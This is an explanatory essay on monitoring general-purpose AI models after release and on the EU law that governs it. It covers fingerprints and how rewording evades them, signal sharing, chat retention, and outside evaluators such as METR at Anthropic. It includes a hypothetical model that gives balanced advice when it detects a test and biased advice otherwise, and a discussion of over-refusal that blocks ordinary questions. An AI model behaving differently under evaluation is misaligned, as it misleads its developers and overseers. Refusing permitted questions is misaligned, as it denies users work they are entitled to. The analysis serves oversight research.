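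Metadata is information attached to a file, such as a digitally signed record of which tool made an image and who edited it. A valid signature is stronger evidence than a statistical pattern. But a screenshot doesn't carry the record, and neither does text copied into a message. Missing metadata therefore doesn't show that a person made the image.

An output fingerprint is a short code that the provider calculates from each answer, stores, and later compares with a suspicious text. The simplest kind changes completely if a single letter is altered. Another kind tolerates small edits better because it uses shingles, which are short overlapping runs of words. Google Cloud may create anonymised shingles from prompts and answers to monitor customers' use of its most advanced models for abuse, rather than to trace a text's origin.

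A 100-word message contains 96 runs of five consecutive words. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them and leaves about 95% intact, so the match is still obvious. Changing every fifth word alters all 96, and a gang could do that by asking another model to rephrase the message. Fingerprints are therefore useful for catching people who copy and paste, but much less so when someone rewords the text to avoid detection.

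### What would help?

Reports from downstream providers would help most with faults in the model itself. Suppose 10 companies build products on the same model, and after an update each finds two cases in which the model gives a child dangerous advice. Each company might dismiss its two cases as bad luck, but if all 10 reported them, the model's provider would see 20 cases that began on the same day. The reports would need only the date, model version, type of failure and number of conversations checked.

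Rao and colleagues found that firms have little incentive to report incidents, and that promises to business customers can prevent firms from sharing logs. Privacy law also limits what they may share. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for making sure their own users follow its rules, but a customer that finds a violation may prefer to deal with it without reporting it. Reports that leave out conversation text would avoid some of these difficulties, but they would do little against fraud, because criminals who build their own products won't report themselves.

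Sharing signals between companies is more promising there. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a scammer, and each of three warning signs is 20 times as common among scammers as among other users. One sign raises the probability that an account belongs to a scammer to only about 0.2%. If the signs are independent, two raise it to about 4% and all three to about 44%. An AI provider, a messaging company and a bank that each saw one sign would have almost no reason to act alone, but together they would have good reason to investigate.

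The companies would first have to establish that their three accounts belong to the same person, which a careful gang can prevent by using different phone numbers and payment cards. Sharing signals would also spread mistakes. At 44%, more than half of the suspects are innocent, and someone who lost access to a chatbot, a messaging app and a bank account on the same day would struggle to get the mistake corrected. Companies should therefore treat a shared signal as a reason to check their own evidence, as OpenAI did with WhatsApp's lead, and never as sufficient grounds for a ban.

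Staged release limits who can use a model until the provider knows more about it. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved partners, while anyone can use Fable 5.2, which adds safeguards to the same underlying model. The provider then at least knows who has the less restricted version. But approved partners are unlikely to include many scammers, so little misuse in the first stage is poor evidence about what the public will do.

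Staged release matters more for open weights because publishing them is irreversible. A developer could offer the model in its own app for several months, then through an API, and publish the weights only if it found no serious problems. The early stages would reveal common faults and some misuse, but not what people will do once they can remove the safeguards. The developer can study part of that risk before publishing the weights by testing copies it has fine-tuned to remove the safeguards.

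## Which legal rules limit monitoring of general-purpose models?

EU law lets the provider of a general-purpose model monitor how people use it, but privacy law limits which conversations the provider may analyse and how long it may keep them. Under the Digital Services Act, authorities can't order an online service to watch everything its users do. Providers may also keep trade secrets and security details from the public. These rules allow a lot of monitoring, but lawmakers wrote most of them before chatbots were common, and courts have not settled how they apply.

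### Permission to analyse private chats

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to chat logs because people write about themselves and others in them. Wünschelbaum explains in *Without Prejudice to What* that the DSA and the AI Act both apply "without prejudice" to the GDPR. A provider therefore can't excuse a privacy breach by pointing to its duty to manage systemic risk. Lewis Silkin (2025) warns that the DSA gives companies no "free pass" and that each use of personal data still needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

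Consent is a poor legal basis for monitoring, because a fraudster would refuse it and nobody has asked the people he writes about. Providers can instead rely on a legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describes the test for training data in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The company must have a legitimate interest and must need the personal data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. Preventing fraud is clearly a legitimate interest, but a provider would probably fail the test if its staff read whole conversations when an automated count would be enough.

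Wünschelbaum argues that other laws help determine which interests are legitimate and what users can reasonably expect. On this reasoning, a provider that must look for systemic risks under the AI Act has a stronger case for checking chats than one that wants ideas for new products. The EDPB (2026) also accepts that a legitimate interest can justify voluntarily searching for illegal content under the DSA. That guidance is for online intermediaries, so a company that just sells access to a model could cite it only by analogy.

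A proposed change to the GDPR may make the legal basis for monitoring clearer. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would let companies rely on a legitimate interest when they develop or operate an AI system or model. Operating a model presumably includes monitoring it. The privacy group noyb says the change would create "massive loopholes for AI". The change is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October, and the European Parliament expects to adopt its own only in February 2027.

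A legal basis for one use doesn't cover every later use. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company may not reuse data in ways incompatible with its original purpose for collecting them. If a provider keeps flagged chats to detect abuse, it can probably use them to improve its abuse classifier. Using them to target adverts would be much harder to justify, and passing them to a bank would need a separate justification. A provider can avoid some of these disputes by telling users about safety monitoring from the start and storing the safety logs separately.

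### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids companies from processing data about health, political opinions, religion, sexuality and a few other subjects unless an exception applies, and a legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. This complicates chatbot monitoring because people ask chatbots about all these subjects, and the provider can't tell which chats are sensitive until it has analysed them.

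The EU's Court of Justice made the problem worse for providers in a 2023 case about Meta, when it held that a single sensitive item brings a whole set of data under the ban if the company collects the items together and can't separate them. A log of a million chats almost certainly contains a sensitive item. During the EDPB's consultation, one organisation warned that applying Article 9 to sensitive data encountered incidentally could hinder efforts to remove illegal and harmful content.

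The user's explicit consent would lift the ban, but it has the same weaknesses as ordinary consent. A law that serves a substantial public interest can also lift the ban, provided the law is proportionate and protects people's rights. Lawmakers could therefore write an exception for safety monitoring, with conditions such as automated analysis first and a strict limit on who may read the results. Without such an exception, it is uncertain whether a provider may legally scan chats for signs of suicidal thoughts, even though most people would want it to.

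Tools that report only on groups of conversations, such as Anthropic's Clio, are less intrusive but still raise the legal question, because the software must process each chat before summarising the group. Replacing names with codes has a similar limit. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and add standards for this kind of coding. A provider that could still link the codes to accounts would remain bound by the GDPR.

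### How long may a provider keep the logs?

Under the GDPR, a company may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period, but the company must be able to justify the one it chooses. Suppose a provider handles a billion conversations a month, of which one in a million is harmful. Extending storage from one month to six would preserve 5,000 more harmful conversations, along with about 5 billion harmless ones. That extension is hard to justify, even though the extra months might have helped the police in the investment scam described earlier.

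Keeping most chats briefly and flagged ones for longer is easier to defend, and Anthropic's consumer service already does this. The provider should also put its reasoning in writing. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) conclude that once a very large platform or search engine has identified systemic risks, the GDPR is likely to require a formal assessment of how those risks affect data protection. They add that collecting less data can help reduce systemic risks.

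A court can override a provider's retention policy. In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if users had asked for the deletion or privacy laws might require it. The newspaper wanted evidence that people used ChatGPT to get its articles, and argued that those people might be especially likely to delete their chats.

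The order suspended OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion for most consumer accounts and for ordinary API customers until 26 September 2025. For more than four months, OpenAI kept chats that these users had deleted, including any about matters as private as an illness or a divorce. EU law gives people a right to have their data erased, except when someone needs the data for a legal claim. It is doubtful that one newspaper's claim justifies keeping the chats of millions of people unconnected to it. A US court order also doesn't count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, which recognises only obligations in EU or member state law. OpenAI could therefore have broken EU law by obeying the US order.

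The dispute later narrowed to a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, which the court ordered OpenAI to hand over. Limiting the dispute to a sample from the start would have protected far more people. Any log a provider keeps to catch criminals may likewise end up as evidence in an unrelated lawsuit. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts, since OpenAI had none of their chats to preserve. This gives businesses another reason to insist on such contracts, which make misuse harder to detect.

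### May the law require a service to monitor its users?

Article 8 of the DSA forbids authorities from imposing a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. Intermediaries may still do either voluntarily. Under Article 7, a host that searches for illegal content in good faith doesn't lose its liability protection merely for searching.

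Two Court of Justice rulings that predate the DSA show roughly where the limit lies. In 2012, the Court held that a Belgian music rights society could not make the social network Netlog filter everything its users stored. In 2019, it allowed national courts to order Facebook to remove posts identical or equivalent to one that a court had already found unlawful. An authority can therefore ask a company to look for something specific, but not to examine everything in case it finds a problem.

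The duty to assess systemic risk doesn't conflict with Article 8 on its face, because a provider can assess a risk without reading every message. Suppose the Commission found that ChatGPT too often helped people buy illegal weapons. It could require OpenAI to run test questions every week and change the model until it helped with fewer of them. An order to scan every conversation for signs of a weapons purchase would almost certainly be unlawful. An order to check a random sample of 100,000 chats a month falls between these two, and no ruling settles whether it would be lawful.

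The conflict could still arise indirectly. A provider's measures have to be "effective", and for some rare harms, scanning every chat may be the only measure that works well. The Commission could then reject each weaker measure without ordering the provider to scan. A provider that expected this would scan every chat and describe the scanning as voluntary.

It is also unclear how much of a chatbot Article 8 protects. It covers information that an intermediary handles for other people, but ChatGPT's model writes the answers itself. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is a host because it stores prompts, which would bring the prompts under Article 8 but perhaps not the answers. A company that only sells access to its model may not be an intermediary at all. The AI Act leaves the DSA's ban in place but contains no similar ban for model providers. Those providers would have to rely on users'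 fundamental rights to privacy and expression, which were also part of the Court's reasoning in the Netlog case.

### Do vague risks lead to censorship?

Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024), in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*, argue that both laws threaten free expression because they define systemic risk loosely. They consider the AI Act's reference to negative effects on "society as a whole" particularly vague, and note that governments often cite public security when they restrict speech. They also object that the Commission, a political body, enforces both laws. They cite a Politico report that Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, wanted investigations into how X and other platforms handled the Israel-Hamas conflict, and got them within weeks. This shows that politicians take an interest in such cases, but it does not show that the investigations lacked grounds.

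Just as an anxious platform company removes too many posts, an anxious chatbot provider would make its model refuse too many questions. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions about an election, and 100 of them come from someone planning a manipulation campaign. A cautious rule blocks 90 of the 100, but also 5% of the rest. The provider can tell the regulator that it stopped 90% of the abuse, but the rule also blocked about 50,000 ordinary questions, which nobody will count unless the regulator asks.

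Defenders reply that the duties concern the design of a service, not particular opinions. Palumbo describes the legal scholar Martin Husovec's view that Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA can't require companies to restrict new types of lawful content. Under this reading, the Commission could ask a platform to slow the spread of all unverified posts, but not to suppress a lawful claim about vaccines. Palumbo points out that no European court has confirmed this reading. He adds that even neutral measures can restrict speech, and that platforms already report restrictions on lawful content among their measures against systemic risk.

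The reply is weaker for chatbots because a change to a model's design usually changes what the model writes, whereas a social network can change its feed without altering any posts. But a refusal doesn't silence the user, who can look elsewhere for the answer. The DSA provides some protection by listing freedom of expression among the rights a provider has to consider, so a good assessment would report wrongful refusals as well as correct ones. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires providers to assess harmful manipulation but leaves most effects on fundamental rights to their judgement, which could encourage over-refusal.

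### Trade secrets and security

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect the trade secrets and source code it obtains from providers. This makes it easier for companies to share evidence with the AI Office, but also keeps that evidence from everyone else. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), when a company that builds on a model requests information it needs, the model's provider may have 14 days to answer but can apparently withhold trade secrets. A tutoring company, for example, might learn that the model has an abuse filter but not how often the filter misses messages from children.

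Keeping some details of monitoring secret protects the public. If a provider announced that it investigates any account with 10 suspicious requests in a month, criminals would keep each account below that number. But the provider could let the public judge the filter without revealing the threshold, by publishing how many test attacks the filter caught and how many innocent users it flagged. Those figures would help an attacker very little.

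The DSA gives researchers a stronger claim to data than the AI Act, which gives them no right to it. According to the DSA's recitals, a provider's commercial interests should not be a reason to refuse data that a vetted researcher needs. Privacy may be the harder obstacle with chatbots, since the most useful data are private conversations. The EDPB left researchers' access out of its 2026 guidelines and plans to address it separately. Until it does, a provider could analyze the conversations on its own servers to answer researchers' questions and release only totals, as Anthropic did in its pilot. The researchers would then have to trust that the provider ran the analysis correctly.

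### Who answers for a modified model?

Under the AI Act, the original provider is responsible for the model, and the company that builds a product on it is responsible for the product. According to Latham & Watkins, a company that modifies a general-purpose model, such as by fine-tuning it, may become a provider itself, but only for its modification.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company can't find out how much was used, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

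Few companies will come close to the limit. The tutoring company's model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the limit is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. For a model of fixed size, training compute is proportional to the amount of text, so if the developer used 30 trillion tokens, the tutoring company would need more than 10 trillion to reach the limit. A very large collection of lessons, at 1 billion tokens, would be 10,000 times too small.

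The compute threshold for becoming a provider spares small companies from duties they could hardly carry out, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Someone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach the threshold. They then have no duties as a model provider, even though they can see the modified copy. The original developer still has duties but can't see it. A better test would also cover any modification that deliberately disables safeguards, however little compute it takes.

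Under the GDPR, the tutoring company is the "controller", the party mainly responsible, because it decides why and how to use its pupils' chats. The model's provider is usually a "processor" and must follow the company's instructions. If the provider analyses the chats for its own safety research, it becomes a controller for that research and needs its own legal basis. The contract between them should therefore specify which checks the provider will run and who will tell the pupils about them.

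A pupil who suffers harm can't claim compensation under the AI Act. Latham & Watkins expect people to claim under other laws, such as the GDPR, so the party that owes compensation may not be the one responsible for monitoring.

### When both laws apply to ChatGPT

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a designated service that meets its DSA duties is presumed to also meet the AI Act's duties for a model embedded in it. The presumption fails if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. *AI Act and DSA* (Karathanasis, 2025) gives the examples of a misaligned model and a model whose capabilities help people cause harm.

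Suppose, for example, that OpenAI finds that ChatGPT recommends one party far more often than voters' stated views justify. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess this bias under the DSA, because elections are among the listed risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the DSA's recitals also name the way algorithms select and amplify information as a source of systemic risk, which fits a chatbot that chooses its sources. If OpenAI assesses and reduces the bias properly, it can argue that it needn't repeat the work under the AI Act, but until January 2027 it has no DSA assessment to rely on.

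Suppose the investigation reveals that the model gives balanced advice whenever it detects a test and biased advice the rest of the time. The DSA still covers the effect on the election, but it was not written for a model whose behaviour in tests misleads its developer, a problem that could affect any of the model's uses. The presumption should then fail, and OpenAI would have to address the problem under the AI Act as well.

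The same bias can also appear outside ChatGPT.

| Where it appears | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, after a web search | OpenAI must assess it | OpenAI can probably rely on the presumption |
| ChatGPT, from training alone | Depends on how far the designation extends | If the DSA doesn't apply, neither does the presumption |
| A newspaper's voting app built on the model | ChatGPT's designation doesn't cover it | The app may be high-risk if its purpose is to influence votes |
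| A customer's covert persuasion campaign through the API | ChatGPT's designation doesn't cover it | Under the Code, OpenAI must always assess harmful manipulation |

OpenAI will need an AI Act assessment for the model whatever the presumption covers, because it sells the same models to other businesses. The presumption may save OpenAI some paperwork, but it appears in a recital, which only helps to interpret the law and isn't binding. The recital also doesn't cover what happens if the AI Office has to judge the model before an auditor has checked whether OpenAI complied with the DSA.

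Privacy law affects how OpenAI can measure bias in ChatGPT's voting advice. It could test ChatGPT with invented voters, as the Dutch data protection authority did, and use no personal data. To learn how real people ask for advice, it would have to analyse chats that reveal political opinions, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects. It would be sensible to start with invented voters and use real chats only for questions the tests can't answer.

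### Is "systemic risk" definite enough to enforce?

Scholars who compare the two laws mostly agree that they are vague, but disagree about why that is a problem. Karathanasis calls the AI Act's definition precise and contrasts it with the DSA, which has none. But he finds enough undefined terms in both laws that companies may carry out long, costly assessments to protect themselves, without preventing much harm. He worries most about small companies, but that concern seems overstated for these duties because few small companies have 45 million users or train models above the compute threshold.

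Palumbo objects more fundamentally that both laws leave political choices to companies and the Commission. Courts have spent decades defining privacy and free expression, but "civic discourse" has no settled legal meaning. It is also unclear whether a company must count environmental harm as a systemic risk. Palumbo compares the problem to a 2012 case in which the Court of Justice found that rules giving border guards powers at sea interfered so seriously with people's rights that the legislature had to decide on them. The comparison is imperfect because a company may restrict speech on its own service without legal authorization, while a border guard needs such authorization to detain anyone.

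Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, argue that both laws could miss the harm from a model that consistently favours some political views without producing anything false or illegal. They argue that lawmakers designed neither law to address this harm, so any protection against it is largely a by-product of rules on safety and illegal content. They also want competition policy to help, since a slight bias matters less if people use many different models.

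The concept is definite enough to punish a company that does not assess the risks of its own service. The Commission fined Temu largely because it had used general information instead of evidence about its own marketplace, and the Commission could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot provider that never tested its voting advice. It would be much harder to fine a provider that measured a small bias, explained why it found the bias acceptable and published the figures, because no law sets a maximum acceptable bias. The Code's risk tiers partly solve this problem by letting the AI Office hold a provider to limits the provider set in advance, although the provider can choose generous limits.

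### What could the DSA evaluation change?

The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* invites comments until 22 January 2027. Two of the listed subjects are directly relevant to chatbots, namely which services the DSA covers and how it interacts with other laws. The evaluation could recommend that the DSA state whether a chatbot's designation includes answers given without a search. It could also recommend making recital 118 a binding article and confirming that checking a sample of chats is compatible with Article 8.

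To change the law after an evaluation, the Commission would have to propose an amendment and the Parliament and the Council would have to agree on it, which could take years. Scott expects the review to be largely a formality. He points to the Commission's recent review of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Despite hard lobbying for changes, that review concluded that the rules were working. He also thinks the Commission is reluctant to reopen the DSA while the United States is attacking it.

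The European Commission can act faster through guidelines, which don't require new legislation. *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* explains that the Commission is updating its election guidelines partly because of generative AI. The final version could specify what OpenAI should measure when ChatGPT gives voting advice, well before any amendment to the Act.

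## Who should do the monitoring, and who should check it?

The provider has to do most of the daily monitoring of a general-purpose model. It usually sees more of how people use the model than anyone else, and it can change the model when something goes wrong. But it may lose sales by reporting what it finds, so someone with a legal right to the evidence should check its work. In the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators gained much deeper access to Anthropic and OpenAI, but both companies granted it voluntarily.

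### What each candidate can see and compel

| Candidate | What it can see | Why it might hide or miss harm | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Conversations in its own products, and its own tests | Bad news can delay a release or cost sales | Changes to its own model, and bans on users |
| Deployer | What happens to the people its tool affects | It chose the tool and may have no staff to check it | Little, though it can stop using the tool |
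| Independent evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to show | It needs the company's goodwill to keep its access | Nothing, unless a law or contract provides for it |
| Academic researcher | Public behaviour, plus some internal data under the DSA | Research is slow and funding is short | Nothing directly, but a regulator can order access for DSA research |
| Regulator | What companies file and what it demands | It has few specialists and must know what to ask for | Documents, access to models, corrections and fines |

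A deployer such as a hospital can compare an AI tool's advice with what later happened to the patients, which the tool's provider usually can't do. But the managers who bought the tool may not want to publicise its failures, and a small clinic may have nobody to make the comparison. University researchers have more reason to publicise failures, because finding a fault can advance their careers, but by the time an 18-month project ends, the provider may have already replaced the model they studied.

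### Dividing the work inside a company

Under Measure 8.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk. The Code suggests who should hold each one:

- **Ownership:** Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of product, manage that risk and respond to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners, checks their work and carries out risk assessments. This person must not also run research or product development.
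- **Assurance:** Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the company's risk management is adequate, with outside help "as appropriate".
- **Oversight:** A board committee or another suitable independent body supervises the whole process.

"Monitoring" in this list means watching the company's own procedures, not the model. A provider that divides the work this way is presumed to comply with the measure, but it may choose another arrangement. In a small company, a single board member can be mainly responsible for oversight.

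Suppose the head of product reports that a classifier catches 95% of conversations in which users plan to harm themselves. The chief risk officer's staff test it on new conversations and find that it catches only 70%. The head of audit then discovers that the first figure came from the same examples the engineers had used to tune the classifier. The board committee can now hold back the next release until the classifier improves. If the head of product had held all the responsibilities, the board would have seen only the 95% figure.

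The arrangement is weaker when everyone involved wants the release to go ahead. The Code tries to counter this by requiring the board to make sure these staff have enough people, money, information and computing power. It also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

On 28 October 2026, the EU published a guide to these rules, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, under the name of DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department. The guide concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it considers most in need of clarification. It analyses the measure's wording and purpose, draws on best practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a list of priorities and a detailed checklist. The AI Office could use such a checklist to confirm that a company has a chief risk officer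 with no product duties, but it would find it much harder to tell whether the head of product listens to that officer.

### What the Code offers outside evaluators

After releasing a model, a provider that follows the Code must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it. The evaluators get the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards, which lets them study what a user could do after getting around the safeguards. The provider doesn't have to give this access for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

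An evaluator counts as independent only if it doesn't depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management, and is free to reach its own conclusions. The provider chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria.

Evaluators who publish a weakness might fear a lawsuit or a blocked account, so the Code forbids legal and technical retaliation. To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after the provider learns of the findings. The delay gives the provider time to repair a weakness before criminals read about it. It can be longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially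 increase the systemic risk. The provider would be the first to judge whether a case is exceptional.

A provider can skip the outside evaluations that the Code requires before release if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluators. A public call lasting 20 business days can count as such a search. A provider that skips the evaluations must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

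The main gap for monitoring is that these rules give evaluators access to the model but not to records of its use. An evaluator might show that a model gives dangerous medical advice when a question contains a spelling mistake, but couldn't find out how many people had asked such questions or whether the provider's classifiers had detected the problem.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

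The autumn 2026 arrangements could fill part of this gap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but that evaluators can see this information and publish their conclusions. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

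According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the six members of the METR team have company hardware, desks and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require some redactions.

In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares both arrangements with the terms of an earlier METR review, described in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

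| Arrangement | Scope | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier review for Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could redact any part | Anthropic could veto it |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Employee-like access | Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did | Anthropic has no veto |
| OpenAI's four assessors | A scope agreed with each assessor | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

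METR's first report from its deeper access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much redaction can matter. It examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

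METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't judge for themselves where in that range the true figure lies. A UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

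Under the earlier terms, Anthropic had broader rights but redacted nothing, probably because Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only one internal document, while the later team had seen much more that competitors would like to know. Deeper access can produce a better-informed verdict that the public is less able to check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

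The public has still learned things through outside access that it would not otherwise have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. Outside review can also lead a company to correct itself. After reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version.

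These reviews cover other subjects, so they don't show how well Anthropic monitors its users. An embedded team could examine that monitoring too, for example by checking how many alarms staff closed without reading the conversation.

### Is an embedded evaluator independent enough?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to withdraw. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

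The criticism appeared in September, before METR published its first report from inside Anthropic. Since then, METR has publicly contradicted the company on a sensitive subject, which is some evidence against capture. METR also took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it received free use of the company's models.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor who meets resistance has legal powers to fall back on, while METR can only complain publicly or leave. Expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic, but a company hiding something serious might accept the embarrassment. METR's presence at both companies makes it easier to compare them, but one small organisation's blind spots could then affect the checks on two of the leading developers.

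### Checks required by law

An audit required by law doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. Illinois's SB 315 became the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

The platforms' record under the DSA suggests that an annual audit can be thorough or can fail to establish whether the safeguards work, which matters most. To test this, an auditor could use ordinary accounts to hold 200 invented conversations about fraud and count how many the provider's monitoring flags. If it flagged 150, the true detection rate for such conversations would probably lie between about 69% and 81%. The auditor wouldn't need to read real users' messages, and the provider couldn't prepare for the test if it didn't know the accounts or dates.

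Such tests would be most useful where the law links assessment before release to supervision afterwards, so that a failure in use leads to a new assessment. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) compares 24 countries' arrangements as of 31 August 2026. More than 40% of them (at least ten countries) have relatively stable arrangements for independent verification and continuing review. Only about a quarter have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

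The 40% figure is an upper limit on how many countries make the link, because it includes both the top and second grades. To reach the top grade, a country must require an assessment before use, supervise systems afterwards and publish findings, among other things. But a country can reach the second grade with a voluntary certification scheme and published results, without supervising anything after release. The grades are also based on public documents and do not measure how well the arrangements work.

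EU law links the stages before and after release for France, Germany and Italy, the three EU members in the comparison. For the most capable models, the Code does this through the Model Report and its updates. The link for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. The UK and the US have relied on voluntary agreements under which government institutes test models before release. Stein and colleagues suggest extending those agreements to cover post-release data.

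### Should governments collect the data themselves?

An audit examines one company at a time, so it can miss a problem that spans several. Stein and colleagues argue that governments should collect usage and incident data from the whole industry, because governments have the authority to require reports from companies and to act on the results. The data they suggest collecting include usage by sector and region, how often a service is unavailable, how many requests it declines, and how many accounts it closes for misuse.

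One recommendation is to start with incidents that are already public, since this costs little. Governments could then ask companies for figures, and legally require those that are critical to safety. Voluntary reporting is more flexible than mandatory reporting, but the companies that share the most may not be typical.

The monitoring of medicines, the main precedent for monitoring AI systems after deployment, shows why pooling reports helps. Suppose a million people take a drug, and 5,000 doctors treat 200 of them each. Liver failure affects one in 10,000 of these patients, compared with one in 50,000 similar people who don't take the drug. About 4,900 of the doctors see no cases, and nearly all the others see just one, which could easily be bad luck. A regulator that receives every report sees 100 cases, when it would expect only 20 if the drug had no effect, which is a strong reason to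 investigate.

To calculate the expected 20 cases, the regulator needs to know how many people take the drug. It also needs to know how many cases go unreported. If doctors reported only one case in ten, the regulator would see 10 cases, and a careless comparison with the expected 20 would make the drug look protective.

A government could use the same method for chatbots, with incident reports in place of the doctors' reports and usage figures in place of prescriptions. This would be harder because a provider may update a model every few weeks, while a drug's formula stays the same. There is also often nobody to examine the person who followed a chatbot's advice, as a doctor examines a patient.

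Evidence from other industries is encouraging but mixed. Stein and colleagues cite research that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective action. Investigations by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. Collecting reports may therefore achieve little where nobody has the resources to act on them.

Stein and colleagues warn that monitoring funded by industry can be of low quality. Governments could instead charge companies a fee, as the European Commission does under the Digital Services Act, and choose the analysts themselves. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Studying one question in the same detail at 30 companies would occupy about 18 people for a year. A large government could afford their salaries, but it might struggle to recruit them because AI companies also want to hire such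 specialists.

Regulatory capture is also a risk, because officials can grow too close to the companies they supervise, particularly if they hope to work for them later. Secrecy makes this worse. Stein and colleagues note that conflicts between commercial interests and public safety can arise when governments promise companies full confidentiality. Publishing totals for each company would let journalists and researchers notice if a regulator had ignored a bad result, though some details of misuse would still have to stay secret.

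**State access to private data.** Many people would stop confiding in chatbots if they thought the government could read their messages. But most of the proposed data are aggregated, like the data the UK's statistics office already receives from payment companies. Stein and colleagues would collect only anonymised chat logs, and only with users' consent, though users who consent may not be typical.

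Totals can still expose people. If a report showed that four people in a small town had asked about claiming asylum, the police might be able to guess who they were. The law should therefore set a minimum group size and keep the figures in a statistics office that can't share them with the police. Investigators who need the conversations behind a particular death can ask a court for them, which is a much narrower power than permanent access to everyone's chats.
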